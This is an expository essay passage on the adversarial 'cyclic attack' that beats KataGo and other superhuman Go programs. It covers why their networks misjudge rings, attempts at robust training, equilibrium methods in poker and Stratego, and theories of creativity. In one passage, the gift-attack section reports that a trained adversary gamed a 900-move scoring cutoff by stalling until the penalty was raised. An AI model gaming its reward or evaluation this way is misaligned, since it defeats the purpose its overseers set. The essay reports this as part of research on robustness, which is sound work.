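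This is non-transitivity, a cycle in which the adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats professionals, and even novices beat the adversary. It shows that the adversary wins by exploiting a particular weakness in KataGo rather than by being a better player. The adversary may have been at a disadvantage against humans because its search still predicted their moves with KataGo's network. Wang and colleagues doubt that a better model of people would have helped much, because the adversary also does badly against some other versions of KataGo.

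One of those versions, a very early and weak network, resisted the finished adversary better than much stronger ones did. When it is far ahead, it makes many unnecessary defensive moves, as human beginners do, and some of them happen to save the ring. A stronger network usually plays where it can gain more, which is better Go as long as it evaluates the ring correctly.

Czarnecki and colleagues had argued that games like Go become more transitive as players get stronger. That may well hold among programs that are all trained to play well, but the adversary was trained specifically to beat KataGo, and one such opponent is enough to make a rating misleading.

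### Other programs and a human attacker

Without further training, the adversary won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero (6.1 per cent) and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo (3.5 per cent). Both opponents played at a level that Wang and colleagues consider superhuman. The adversary's search still predicted the replies KataGo would make, which repeatedly differed from the moves these opponents played.

A beginner would expect to win none of those games. In the comments on *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, a post on the forum LessWrong, the paper's co-author Tony Wang calculates that a player who scored 3.5 per cent against the world's top-ranked human would be among the top 250. The adversary won its games against both programs with the cyclic attack. In the same discussion, KataGo's creator, David Wu, says he tried test positions on Leela Zero, ELF and a third program, MiniGo, and that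 all three badly misjudged the rings.

Pelrine, one of the paper's authors, learned the attack by studying the adversary's games and then played without computer help. He won 14 of 15 games against JBXKata005, the strongest bot available on KGS at the time. The bot ran a customised KataGo and had no connection with the team. He also beat KataGo and Leela Zero when each searched with 100,000 visits.

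Pelrine then gave JBXKata005 three, five and finally nine handicap stones, and won each time. A professional who received nine stones would almost never lose to anyone. Shin Jin-seo, by contrast, needed two handicap stones when he beat KataGo by conventional play in 2026.

Other people have since used the attack against KataGo, Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and the Chinese program FineArt, among others. It takes skill, because the attacker must keep the inner group alive, surround the ring and hold enough of the rest of the board for the capture to win the game. Pelrine's level in Go is roughly equivalent to an international master's in chess, according to the LessWrong post. But the attack is a general method that a person can adapt to new positions, which is a large part of why it is more serious than a memorised trick. Lee Sedol's move 78 also upset a strong program, but Lee could not repeat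 the success in the next game.

### Why KataGo misjudges the ring

KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at more than 99 per cent for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. The adversary's estimates change much more gradually. This difference suggests that KataGo doesn't detect the danger at all, rather than detecting it and choosing a bad defence.

To find out what the network responds to, Wang and colleagues compared pairs of nearly identical positions, one with a complete ring and the other with a gap in the ring. In one pair, changing the colour of a single stone left the best move and the fate of every group the same but greatly changed KataGo's evaluation.

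The researchers then compared the network's activations for the two positions. The activations were fairly similar in layer 25, but in layer 26, two or three of the 256 channels (each a map of numbers covering the board) differed strongly across the whole board. The same channels had changed in a later KataGo network whose developers had added ring positions to its training. When the researchers altered a stone in a ring that was already broken, these channels showed nothing unusual.

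This is good evidence that the ring itself triggers the error, but weaker evidence about where the error begins. Other measurements showed that the retrained network starts to differ from the old one at around layer 21, so the error seen at layer 26 may have begun earlier.

Wu's explanation is that the network counts some liberties more than once. At the time, KataGo used a convolutional network like AlphaGo Zero's. To count the liberties of a long chain, such a network has to pass partial totals from each point to its neighbours, one layer at a time. This works for a chain with ends, but in a ring a total can travel all the way round and pick up the same liberties again. The network might therefore count 16 or 24 liberties for a ring that has 8.

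KataGo's inputs mark only groups with one, two or three liberties, so the network has to compute larger counts itself. That might be why its estimate often collapses only when the ring is almost captured.

The LessWrong post's author doubted that this explanation was complete, because KataGo can solve simpler problems involving liberties inside a group. Wu answered that KataGo fails specifically when there is a large ring. The error went away when he opened the ring but kept the inner group surrounded. Wu was more than 70 per cent confident that the explanation was broadly right.

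Tseng, McLean and colleagues later built a Go program with a transformer, which can connect distant points directly (*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, 2024). Cyclic attacks beat it too, so passing information between neighbours can't be the only cause. A commenter on *Go has been un-solved*, the LessWrong post's original version, suggests a broader cause. Programmers who write a routine to trace connected points often forget to record which points it has already visited. Such a routine uses less memory and works correctly unless the points form a loop. A network of either type could learn a similar shortcut if loops were rare enough in its training.

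### Why self-play did not correct the mistake

Wu guesses that large rings that are not already safe occur naturally in fewer than one game in a thousand, and that a notable case turns up in top professional play only once every few years. Because these positions are rare, a network that counts liberties wrongly in them loses very little accuracy overall, so training puts little pressure on it to learn a more complicated method.

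Self-play makes this worse because both players share the same network. Suppose a vulnerable ring appears in one of KataGo's training games. Both sides rate it as safe, so its owner doesn't defend it and the opponent doesn't attack it. If the ring isn't captured, its owner usually wins, and the result seems to confirm the mistaken evaluation.

A player that expects good replies also has little reason to make the adversary's preparations. The adversary gives up most of the board early, which would lose against an opponent that understood the ring. Even the odd openings and poor moves that Wu added to KataGo's training don't amount to a 150-move plan meant only to exploit one error.

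A mathematical result gives a reason to expect self-play to remove such weaknesses. In fictitious play, which the mathematician George Brown proposed in 1951, each player repeatedly chooses the best response to the opponent's average behaviour so far. In a finite two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, the players' average strategies provably approach a Nash equilibrium, where neither player can do better by changing strategy alone. No opponent can exploit an equilibrium strategy in such a game.

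Rock-paper-scissors shows why the average matters. A player that responds only to the opponent's latest choice cycles through rock, paper and scissors forever. A player that responds to the opponent's whole record switches less and less often, and its overall proportions of rock, paper and scissors approach a third each, a mix that no opponent can beat in the long run.

KataGo's training meets few of the proof's conditions. It plays against a recent version of itself, not the average of its whole history. Its limited tree search finds good moves but not an exact best response. Its network can't store a separate answer for every position, so a change that improves play in common positions may leave an error in rare ones. The proof also describes only what happens in the limit and gives no bound on how long training takes.

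Go is simpler than rock-paper-scissors in one respect, since the players see everything and perfect play requires no random choices. A program that visited every position often enough and remembered each value exactly could provably work out perfect play. That proof doesn't apply to KataGo, because Go has roughly 10^172 possible positions and KataGo's 57 million training games contained perhaps 10^10. KataGo's play in all other positions depends on how well its network generalises.

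### Does "superhuman" still fit?

After losing to AlphaGo, Lee Sedol described Go programs as "an entity that cannot be defeated". *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* (Gleave, McLean and colleagues, 2023) quotes this remark alongside Pelrine's win, which disproves it. It is harder to say whether KataGo is still superhuman, because people use "superhuman" in different ways.

The LessWrong post argues that there are probably no superhuman Go programs, since strong human players can beat the best ones. One commenter objected that a computer had found the winning strategy, using up to 14 per cent as much training as KataGo. The post's author replied that chess players also prepare with computers, and nobody says the computer won the game.

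The reply argues convincingly that Pelrine deserves credit for his wins, because he had to understand the idea and apply it to positions he had never seen. But his wins show that people can beat KataGo once they know its weakness, not that they play Go better in general. KataGo had been public since 2019, and many professionals used it, yet Wang and colleagues know of nobody who had exploited this weakness before.

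In Scientific American's *Can AI Be Superhuman?* (2024), Adam Gleave says his team had started writing "typically superhuman". Wu calls strong Go programs "superhuman on average" but not in the worst cases. In ordinary use, people still say "superhuman" without such qualifiers. In *Go Lives*, for example, the Go teacher Nate Morse called KataGo "100% superhuman" when Lantz asked him about Shin Jin-seo's match.

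Wu's distinction fits the results best. Morse is right about games in which both players simply try to play well, and the need for a two-stone handicap supports him. But a strong amateur who knew the cyclic attack could beat the KataGo of 2022 even when KataGo had nine extra stones.

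## Attempts to make Go programs robust

Tseng and colleagues tested three defences against the cyclic attack by training new adversaries against each improved program. For each defence, at least one adversary won more than half its games while the program was searching enough to play at a superhuman level. These results are surprising because a strong player can explain the danger to a novice in a few minutes, so a superhuman program should be able to learn it from examples.

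### Three measures of robustness

Tseng and colleagues judge a program by three standards.

One test checks for blunders that a person would not make. A hypothetical observer who knows how the game will go hands some of the program's moves to a human player of ordinary skill. The program fails if that player, without knowing what is coming, would reliably and deliberately do much better. The improvement must be deliberate because a beginner may save a ring by accident when capturing stones that are already dead. Every program in the study failed, because an amateur can nearly always save the ring by capturing the small group inside it.

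Another measure is the computing needed to train a successful adversary, usually given as a percentage of the computing used to train the program itself. An experiment can only set an upper limit on this amount, because a better method might need less. For an adversary that wins half its games, the true figure can't exceed 100 per cent, since an attacker could repeat the program's training and produce an equally strong player.

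The third measure is how quickly a program's results against an adversary improve as it searches more. Tseng and colleagues compare this with how quickly its results improve against a copy of itself whose search stays fixed. All the defended programs needed a larger increase in search against the strongest adversaries than they did to beat their own copies.

### Training on ring positions

In December 2022 KataGo's developers began using hand-written positions based on the cyclic attack to start 0.08 per cent of its self-play games. When a game starts with a vulnerable ring on the board, whether the ring is captured can decide who wins, and training on the result corrects the value network. The developers later added other ring positions that online players had found, and the share of games starting from such positions grew to a few tenths of a per cent.

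This worked against the original adversary, whose win rate fell sharply, but only after several hundred million training steps. Wang and colleagues then resumed the adversary's training against the May 2023 network, and Tseng and colleagues did the same against the two later networks.

| KataGo network | Adversary's total training, as a share of KataGo's | Adversary's wins at 4,096 visits | At 65,536 visits |
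| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| May 2023 | 13% | 47% | – |
| December 2023 | 13% | 65% | 27% |
| May 2024 | 9% | 75% | 56% |

The adversary for the December 2023 network built nearly the same shape inside the ring every time, whereas the original adversary had varied it. Tseng and colleagues suspect that retraining had left fewer weaknesses to exploit, so the adversary had to be more precise. In February 2024, KataGo's developers added positions from this adversary's games to the training data. The adversary's win rate at 4,096 visits dropped to 3 per cent against the May 2024 network.

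The next adversary beat the May 2024 network with a larger, oblong ring. It began from the adversary for the May 2023 network and needed 293 more V100-days of training, less than 1 per cent of the computing used to train the KataGo network it defeated. Tseng and colleagues stopped training while its win rate was still rising, because games against a KataGo that searches deeply take a lot of computing. They estimate that the May 2024 network is superhuman at 64 visits, but it lost most of its games to the adversary even when it searched about a thousand times as much.

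Pelrine also learned the new attacks. Retraining had made the narrow version hard for a person to carry out, and he needed more than 20 attempts to beat the December 2023 network with it at 512 visits. The version with the larger ring remained fairly easy, and he used it to beat the same network at 4,096 visits on his third attempt.

These results may not hold for current versions of KataGo. In May 2024, its developers began releasing larger and stronger networks, which Tseng and colleagues did not attack because they would have had to change their software. KataGo has since begun moving to transformers. Published attacks on the later networks, if any exist, are hard to find.

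### The gift attack

Tseng and colleagues also looked for weaknesses unrelated to rings. They took an early version of the original adversary that had not yet learned the cyclic attack and trained it against the December 2023 network. This adversary won 91 per cent of games at 512 visits, after 6 per cent as much training as KataGo had received.

The adversary gets KataGo to add a stone next to one of its own, then captures both by playing a single stone. KataGo now needs to recapture that stone, but doing so would restore the board to how it was before KataGo added its stone, and the rules forbid repeating a position. The exchange brings one of the adversary's dead groups back to life, which can decide the game.

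This mistake is strange because KataGo had trained under the rule against repetition, and its network has an input that marks the moves the rule forbids. Even without the rule, the gift would gain nothing, because recapturing would only restore the earlier board.

More search is a much better defence against the gift attack than against the cyclic attack, and the gift adversary's win rate falls steeply above 1,024 visits. Only a few moves separate the gift from the damage it causes, so KataGo detects the danger if it searches a little further along that line. In the cyclic attack, the decisive mistake can come almost any number of moves before the capture. Pelrine could reproduce the gift attack against KataGo without search, but he failed at 256 and 512 visits.

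The developers' new training positions also fixed this weakness, at least against the same adversary, which lost all 200 of its test games against the May 2024 network at 512 visits.

While training this adversary, Tseng and colleagues stopped games after 900 moves and scored the board as it stood. The adversary learned to exploit this rule by dragging games out with long capturing fights, and 59 per cent of games reached the limit. It might have learned to stall in positions that would score as wins but lose if played to the end. The researchers began counting games that reached the limit as losses, which cut the share to 22 per cent. They then made the penalty larger than the one for the heaviest ordinary defeat, and the stalling stopped.

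### Nine rounds of attack and defence

KataGo's developers used few ring positions, partly because they cared more about ordinary strength. Tseng and colleagues gave robustness a higher priority. They started with the 2022 KataGo and the original adversary and trained them in turn for nine rounds. In each round, KataGo played 18 per cent of its training games against the latest adversary and the rest against itself to preserve its general skill. Then the adversary trained against the improved KataGo until it won most of its games or reached a compute limit.

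KataGo learned each defence quickly, winning more than 95 per cent of games at 256 visits against the adversary it was training on. It rarely reached 100 per cent, even though that adversary was a terrible player in every other respect. It also remained good at beating the adversaries from earlier rounds. The training lowered its strength in ordinary play by about 107 Elo points at 4,096 visits, but it was still clearly superhuman.

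Every new adversary found another way to capture a ring. One built a very large group inside it, and others started capturing fights there. The ninth ended up using a small diamond of stones. To a person these are all the same attack, and the same defence works against them, but KataGo's network had to learn each variation more or less separately.

The ninth adversary won 59 per cent of games at 4,096 visits and 42 per cent at 65,536 against KataGo, which had not trained against it. It still won 36 per cent of games at 4,096 visits against the December 2023 network, which the developers had retrained themselves and which the adversary had never trained against. The two programs had trained on different ring positions but kept some of the same weaknesses.

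An adversary that has followed the defence through nine rounds has an advantage that a real attacker might lack. Tseng and colleagues therefore trained another adversary, starting from an early version that did not yet know the cyclic attack, and let it play only against the final KataGo. It also learned to capture rings, but by using bamboo joints. A bamboo joint consists of two pairs of stones with a gap of one line between them. Normally an opponent cannot cut it, because if the opponent plays on one point in the gap, the owner plays on the other. The adversary got KataGo to build these joints into its ring and then threatened to cut one. KataGo connected, filling one of its own last liberties, and lost the entire ring on the next move.

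This adversary won 81 per cent of games at 512 visits but only 4 per cent at 4,096. Another, which passed on its first few turns, won 91 per cent at 512 visits and 5 per cent at 4,096. The original adversary had beaten the 2022 KataGo in 97 per cent of games at 4,096 visits, so the nine rounds did provide protection against an attacker who starts afresh, provided that KataGo searches enough.

The protection may not last. The ninth adversary shows that KataGo can still lose to rings at high visit counts, so these two adversaries may have failed to find the rings that work. When its progress stalled, the bamboo-joint adversary had used less than 5 per cent as much computing as the program it attacked. The original adversary also made little progress for a few hundred V100-days before it suddenly improved.

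The experiment was also less thorough than its nine rounds suggest. The adversaries from rounds five, six and eight did poorly once KataGo had 16 or more visits, so KataGo trained its next defence against weak attackers. Training the adversaries took a total of 5,114 V100-days, and training the defender took 282. With more compute, a defender could train every adversary properly, and this experiment doesn't rule out that KataGo would then become robust.

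### A transformer instead of a convolutional network

Wu suspected that the programs miscount liberties, an error that depends on passing information from point to point around the ring. Tseng and colleagues' transformer instead divides the board into about a hundred two-by-two-point squares, and in every layer each square can draw on information from all the others.

The researchers trained the network from random weights on its own games, so it could not inherit the mistake from KataGo. It learned more slowly than a convolutional network but reached about the level of the best human players at 32,768 visits. At 65,536 visits, it beat the 7-dan professional Yilun Yang and won one of two games against Ryan Li, a 4-dan professional.

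The transformer lost 78 per cent of games at 65,536 visits to an adversary trained against it. That adversary's total training took more than four times as much computing as the transformer's. The original adversary provides better evidence of the transformer's vulnerability. It had never played a transformer before, yet it won 2.5 per cent of games against this one at 512 visits, similar to its results against ELF OpenGo.

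The transformer misevaluated rings even on a small 11 by 11 board. In one position that Black was winning, it estimated White's chance of winning at 79.9 per cent with 512 visits. When the researchers changed one stone to break the ring, the estimate dropped to 1.7 per cent, which was about right. With 2,048 visits, the transformer also evaluated the original position correctly.

This makes it very unlikely that convolution is the main cause. The transformer had only 16 layers, and a much deeper one might do better, but depth should matter less on a small board. A convolutional network that Tseng and colleagues trained in the same way became vulnerable while still weaker than the transformer, so transformers may have a slight advantage. Another group's hybrid of the two also resisted ring positions better than a purely convolutional network but remained vulnerable. KataGo's switch to transformers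 may therefore help a little but is unlikely to solve the problem by itself.

### Self-play or poor generalisation

Two explanations remain. One is that a program that trains against a copy of itself never faces an opponent that finds the moves it misses. The other is that deep networks may learn shortcuts that work for ordinary groups but fail for rings, regardless of the opponent.

Tseng and colleagues consider the self-play process a likely cause. The transformer's vulnerability appeared early in training and showed no sign of going away as it got stronger, as one would expect if its opponents in self-play never exploited the mistake. Its loss to Li also supports this explanation. Li chose the Flying Dagger, a notoriously difficult joseki, and got a large early advantage when the program misplayed it. Early versions of KataGo, which used a different type of network but also learned by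 self-play, had the same weakness until the developers added positions from the joseki by hand.

Adding training positions fixed the joseki problem but not the ring problem. A joseki is a limited set of sequences, whereas rings come in endless shapes and sizes, so the network needs a general rule to handle them. In the nine-round experiment, KataGo played nearly a fifth of its training games against an opponent that was trying to capture a ring. It still failed on shapes that a person would treat as the same, so a lack of examples can't be the whole problem.

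The two explanations are compatible. Self-play can explain why the mistake survives ordinary training, and poor generalisation can explain why retraining repairs only the variations the program has seen. But the repairs may also have failed because they came too late. Tseng and colleagues began with a finished network that already had some way of judging groups, and further training may have added exceptions to that method instead of replacing it. A network that faced capable attackers from the start of training might learn a better method.

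### Training against a population

One way to provide such attackers is to train against a population of players. A method called policy-space response oracles calculates the best mixture of the existing players, trains a new player to beat that mixture, adds it to the population and repeats. In rock-paper-scissors, if the population starts with a player that always chooses rock, the method adds one that always chooses paper, then one that always chooses scissors. The best mixture is then a third of each, and no new player can beat it.

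Go may need many more than three players. The nine-round experiment was a crude version of this method, because games from every earlier round stayed in KataGo's training data. Training its adversaries took an average of 568 V100-days each. At that rate, training a hundred of them would take more compute than the whole training of the May 2024 network. Tseng and colleagues therefore want ways to produce a wide variety of attacks with less compute.

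*Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (Samvelyan, 2024) describes MADRID, a method that searches a video football game for situations a program handles badly, without training an opponent to bring them about. It divides the pitch into 160 cells by the position of the ball, repeatedly alters the situations it has collected, and keeps those in which the program does worst compared with another player. A similar method could collect ring positions in Go, but many of them might be impossible for any opponent to bring about in a real game.

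Samvelyan also trained players against a population of opponents in laser tag and car racing. The method chooses the opponent and the map together, because the opponent and the map that are each hardest on average don't necessarily make the hardest pair. This fits KataGo's problem well, since the ring is dangerous only when the opponent knows how to attack it.

A program can beat people without population training. In *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) trained a program for an online strategy game with hidden information by plain self-play, rewarding it only for winning. It beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18. In a shorter account of the project, Straka and Schmid say they deliberately dropped population training. The first opponent still won about a quarter of the games, and it's unclear from the score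 alone whether those wins came from luck or from a weakness that a trained adversary could exploit much more often.

### Training towards an equilibrium: poker

Tseng and colleagues also suggest methods that aim for a Nash equilibrium. These methods come mostly from games with hidden information, where a good player has to be unpredictable. Suppose the pot in a poker game holds one chip, and a player bets one more with either an unbeatable hand or a worthless one. By calling, the opponent risks one chip to win two. If a third of the bets are bluffs, calling and folding are equally good, so the opponent cannot profit from knowing the player's strategy. If the player bluffs less, the opponent should always fold, and the player can then gain by bluffing more. Self-play can cycle between strategies here, as in rock-paper-scissors.

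Counterfactual regret minimisation, the standard method in poker, keeps a running total of how much better each action would have done in each situation. It chooses actions in proportion to their positive totals. As in fictitious play, the average of its strategies over time approaches an equilibrium.

Poker also has versions small enough for researchers to calculate exploitability exactly. In 2015 a group at the University of Alberta did this for two-player hold'em with fixed bet sizes. No opponent, however strange its style, could win more than about a thousandth of a big blind (the larger of the two forced bets) per hand on average from their program. The program almost never just matched the big blind as its first action, a play that people had long disagreed about.

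With unlimited bet sizes, the game is too large for this calculation. Many programs of the time solved a simplified version that treated similar hands as identical, then used that solution to play the real game. In 2017, researchers tried a simple attack that chose each action as if the attacker would only check or call afterwards. It beat several leading programs by more than three big blinds per hand, while a player who folded every hand would have lost only three quarters of a big blind per hand. The programs had been close to an equilibrium of the simplified game, but this did not protect them against an opponent who exploited the differences that the simplified game ignored.

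Tseng and colleagues point out that programs using regret minimisation have also beaten professional poker players. The lesson from the simplified programs seems more relevant to Go. A neural network that treats a ring like an ordinary chain also ignores a difference, and no equilibrium method removes the error unless training reaches positions where the difference matters. Go doesn't require unpredictable play, so the circling among strategies that these methods prevent is probably not KataGo's main problem.

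### Stratego

In Stratego, each player secretly arranges 40 pieces of different ranks and tries to capture the opponent's flag. A piece's rank stays hidden until it fights. There are more than 10^33 possible arrangements, compared with 1,326 possible starting hands in Texas hold'em, so the usual poker methods require far too much computation.

DeepMind's program DeepNash learned Stratego by self-play without search. Its training penalised departures from a reference strategy until play settled, then made the result the new reference and repeated. In theory, this leads towards an equilibrium instead of circling it. DeepMind (2022) wrote that DeepNash was therefore very hard to exploit, and cited its all-time top-three ranking on the online platform Gravon as evidence.

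DeepNash's ranking on Gravon is weak evidence that it is robust. Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*, note that most strong players had left Gravon before DeepNash played there. Its opponents also didn't know that they were playing a program or that its strategy was fixed, so they had no reason to look for a weakness and try it again. At the 2023 world championship, where players knew they were facing DeepNash, it won 19 demonstration games and lost 9, including losses to most of the highest-ranked players who tried it. DeepMind told Sokota and colleagues that DeepNash's code no longer works, so nobody can test it further.

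Sokota and colleagues' program, Ataraxos, is much stronger and cost less than $8,000 to train. It also learns by self-play, with a penalty that keeps its play close to random at first and then gradually weakens. When the researchers weakened the penalty too fast, the program improved quickly at first, but its play lost its variety and often became easy to exploit.

Some of its strategies surprised expert players. It often puts valuable pieces near the front and the flag in a back corner, which people consider hard to defend. It avoids moves that would reveal what a piece is. It uses some common bluffs less often than people do, but tries others that people consider far too risky. When it is behind, it stalls and harasses its opponent so persistently that some players find this rude.

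Before each move, Ataraxos estimates what the hidden pieces are and simulates continuations in which its own network plays both sides. This search raised its rating from 2,095 to 2,218. A penalty keeps the chosen move close to what the network would have played without search. When Sokota and colleagues removed the penalty, the rating fell to 1,733, far below the 2,095 it had without search, because the search exploited quirks in the network's own play that other opponents did not share. Go programs also search as if the opponent chose moves the way they do, and the cyclic attack takes advantage of this.

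In 2025 Ataraxos played 20 games over three weeks against Pim Niemeijer, the most successful Stratego player in history, and won 15, drew 4 and lost 1. This was a much better test than DeepNash's. Niemeijer knew that the program would not adapt to him, had time to prepare between games and received $100 for each win. Ataraxos also won 38 of 40 games against visitors to that year's world championship.

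Even so, one person can try only a handful of ideas in 20 games. KataGo's weakness to rings apparently went unexploited for years. Niemeijer's defeat shows that Ataraxos has no weakness a great player can easily find in three weeks. Its exploitability could still be high, and match results can't measure it. Sokota and colleagues have published their code, so other researchers could try training an adversary against Ataraxos, as Wang and colleagues did against KataGo.

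## What kind of novelty this was

Programs trained to win at Go produced move 37, AlphaGo Zero's new joseki and the cyclic attack on KataGo, and each discovery contradicted something strong players believed. They otherwise have little in common. Move 37 would be a good move against anyone, whereas the program that discovered the cyclic attack loses to beginners. Philosophers and AI researchers have proposed several ways to classify such discoveries, mostly with move 37 in mind, so the joseki and the attack are useful for testing those classifications.

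### Boden's three kinds of creativity

The cognitive scientist Margaret Boden, whose account of creativity is the best known, defines it in *Computer Models of Creativity* (2009) as the ability to generate novel and valuable ideas. An idea may be new only to whoever has it, or new to history. When AlphaGo Zero rediscovered the small avalanche, an old joseki, it was new only to the program. The capturing sequence it played against AlphaGo Master seems to be new to history too.

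Boden then divides creativity into three kinds by how the idea arises. Combinational creativity joins familiar ideas in an unfamiliar way, as when William Harvey described the heart as a pump. Exploratory creativity searches a conceptual space, which is an accepted style of thinking with rules about what fits, such as a school of painting. Transformational creativity changes one of those rules, so that people can have ideas that were impossible before. In Boden's example, chemists thought of organic molecules as open strings of carbon atoms until Friedrich von Kekulé suggested that benzene was a ring, which opened up a new branch of chemistry.

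The cyclic attack is combinational only in the limited sense that a person might describe it as combining a small living group with the capture of the stones around it. The program that found it started from random weights and had no familiar ideas to combine. The same limited sense applies to the AlphaZero plan that surprised a grandmaster by linking a provoked pawn move to a queen sacrifice.

If the conceptual space is the set of all legal games of Go, all three discoveries are exploratory. Such a space still leaves much to discover. In the National Humanities Center's *Can computer models help us to understand human creativity?* (2010), Boden contrasts chess with noughts-and-crosses, where people have already made every possible move countless times. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues also class move 37 as exploratory in the Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI* (2026), and suggest that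 transformational creativity may be a hallmark of superintelligence. Budd and Scarfe agree with the label in *Why Greatness Cannot Be Interpolated* (2026), but still consider the move an authentic discovery that originated in AlphaGo.

The philosopher Marta Halina disagrees. In *Insightful artificial intelligence* (2021), she calls AlphaGo's creativity transformational because Boden's conceptual space is more than a game's rules; it is a way of thinking that a social group shares and values. Go players shared proverbs such as "the second line is the route to defeat", but AlphaGo introduced the giant crawl, a joseki played repeatedly along the second line.

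Boden's text gives this reading some support, since it describes the rules of a style as largely implicit and uses a national cuisine as an example. But the convention against fifth-line shoulder hits was a different sort of rule from the one Kekulé broke. A chemist who assumed that molecules were strings could not have proposed a ring, whereas any Go player could imagine a shoulder hit on the fifth line. Players expected the move to give away too much territory, and AlphaGo corrected that evaluation.

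*Creativity and Markov Decision Processes* (2024) describes Geraint Wiggins's formal version of Boden's theory of creativity. It distinguishes the rules for what belongs in a conceptual space, the strategy for moving through it, and the standard for judging what is found. Self-play changes the strategy, because the policy network learns to consider different moves, but it doesn't change what counts as a legal move or a win.

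Wiggins also argued that transformation is just exploration one level up, in a space of possible rules. Boden replies that exploration leaves the initial rules alone, while transformation alters some of them. But Boden admits that the line is not clear-cut, since even a trivial rule change makes something new possible, and somebody has to judge whether the change is fundamental. *Transforming Exploratory Creativity with DeLeNoX* (2021) treats the difference as one of degree, because biases can confine a search as effectively as hard rules can. This is probably the best argument for Halina's position, since it hardly matters in practice that the rules allow a certain kind of move if people almost never play it.

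Move 37 was a fairly small change, though, because it overturned one convention about one line of the board. The early 3-3 invasion changed more, since it comes up in so many games. But players still think in terms of territory and influence, and Beheim found no upheaval in openings like that of the 1930s. The cyclic attack has barely affected how people play each other. "Exploratory" therefore seems the better label for all three. Boden doesn't mean the term as faint praise, and points out that even Mozart spent most of his time exploring.

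### Search and insight

Halina mainly asks whether AlphaGo solves problems the way insightful animals do. Psychologists test for insight by giving an animal an unfamiliar puzzle. In one, food hangs from a perch on a long string, and a bird has to pull up a length of string, hold it down with a foot, and repeat this until the food arrives. Some ravens manage it on the first trial. Researchers usually attribute such successes to simulating actions before trying them and to understanding general properties of objects, such as rigidity, that carry over to new problems.

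According to Halina, AlphaGo has something like the first ability. Its tree search tries out moves without committing the program to them, including moves to which its policy network gives a low probability. But it lacks the second ability, because it only has knowledge of standard Go on a 19 by 19 board. Tibetan Go awards extra points for occupying all four corner points, and in the Korean variant bangneki the loser pays a fixed wager for every ten points of the margin. People can adapt to these variants after a short explanation, while AlphaGo would need retraining. Bangneki has the same legal moves as ordinary Go, but it is especially awkward for a program with a win-only objective, because giving away points when ahead would reduce its winnings.

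KataGo partly answers this criticism, since it handles several board sizes, rule sets and values of komi. This suggests that AlphaGo was narrow partly because of how its developers chose to train it. But unlike the ravens, which had not practised pulling string, KataGo trained on those variations.

Practice also casts doubt on the ability that Halina does grant AlphaGo. One definition of insight she cites requires a complete solution to emerge suddenly, without trial and error, and researchers try to rule out earlier learning. A crow named Betty became famous for bending a wire into a hook to fetch food, but her feat looked less insightful once researchers learned that wild crows of her species also make hooked tools. AlphaGo had practised on millions of games. Recent KataGo networks give move 37 a substantial prior probability, which suggests that judgement acquired through practice can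 largely account for such a move.

Halina would reply that the position in game 2 was new and that the search evaluated moves in it without having played them before. This is true and makes AlphaGo more flexible than an animal repeating a trained routine. But AlphaGo Zero's joseki and the cyclic attack both emerged gradually over many training games. Kellin Pelrine is the best candidate for having shown insight, since he worked out the attack from the adversary's games and then used it against other programs.

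Halina also suggests why people had missed AlphaGo's ideas. Psychologists use the term functional fixedness for the difficulty of seeing a new use for a familiar object. In the classic experiment, people have to attach a candle to a wall using matches and a box of tacks, and few think of using the box as a shelf. Halina suggests that proverbs and joseki have a similar effect on Go players. This fits the 3-3 invasion well, since players had added the last four moves of the textbook line automatically.

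The cyclic attack, which researchers discovered after Halina's article appeared, shows that programs can have a similar problem. KataGo's network started without human conventions but still learned misleading shortcuts of its own.

### Inventing a game

Demis Hassabis sets a higher standard. According to Budd and Scarfe, he distinguished three tiers of creativity at a 2023 panel: interpolation, extrapolation and invention. In *From games to biology and beyond*, an essay for the tenth anniversary of the Seoul match, Hassabis (2026) describes move 37 as a glimpse of what AI could do. He writes that true invention would mean creating a game "as deep and elegant, and as worthy of study as Go".

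All three Go discoveries fall short of this standard because each is a strategy for an existing game. The standard therefore can't distinguish between them, but it does show a limit of the win-only objective. The rules of Go determine whether a program has won, but nothing comparable determines whether a game it invents is deep or elegant, so someone has to decide what those words mean and how to measure them.

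Producing games is the easier part. In *Can AI create a new game?*, Loukides (2017) challenged researchers to build a program that could invent a game as interesting as chess or Go, and learned within hours that a program called Angelina was already making video games. Self-play can also help evaluate a proposed game. Budd and Scarfe mention that researchers used AlphaZero to explore new chess variants far faster than people could have alone. But people proposed those variants and decided which results made a variant attractive.

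Hardly any human would pass Hassabis's test either. Nobody doubts Lee Sedol's creativity, but he did not invent a game as good as Go. Boden recalls that the AI pioneer Seymour Papert used to warn against the "superhuman human fallacy", the mistake of calling AI a failure because it can't match the greatest human achievements. These points are a good answer to anyone who uses the test to deny that move 37 was creative. Hassabis, however, readily calls AlphaGo's play creative and uses the test as a requirement for a future general AI.

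### Novel and learnable

Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, judge a series of outputs rather than a single idea. They call a system open-ended if an observer finds its outputs both novel and learnable. The observer sees the outputs up to time t and tries to predict a later one, produced at time T. The prediction error is ℓ(t, T), and E denotes its average value.

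- Novelty: for every t and every T > t, there is a still later T′ with E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)].
- Learnability: for every T and every t < t′ < T, E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)].

Something harder to predict always comes later, and having seen more of the past always makes prediction easier. In this invented example, a player tries to predict the moves of successive versions of a Go program.

| Versions studied | Error on version 4 | Error on version 5 | Error on version 6 |
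| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| 1 and 2 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| 1 to 3 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.50 |

The errors grow along each row, so the program keeps producing something new, and they shrink down each column, so studying the program improves predictions. A television showing random static fails the novelty condition, because a viewer soon learns that it is random and then has nothing more to discover. If someone keeps switching it to unrelated random patterns, it stays surprising but fails the learnability condition, because the old patterns don't help the viewer predict the next one.

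Hughes and colleagues give AlphaGo as their first example of an open-ended system. The system's outputs are the successive versions of AlphaGo produced during training. These versions win with moves that professionals would rarely play. People can learn from them, but later versions beat even people who have learned from the earlier ones.

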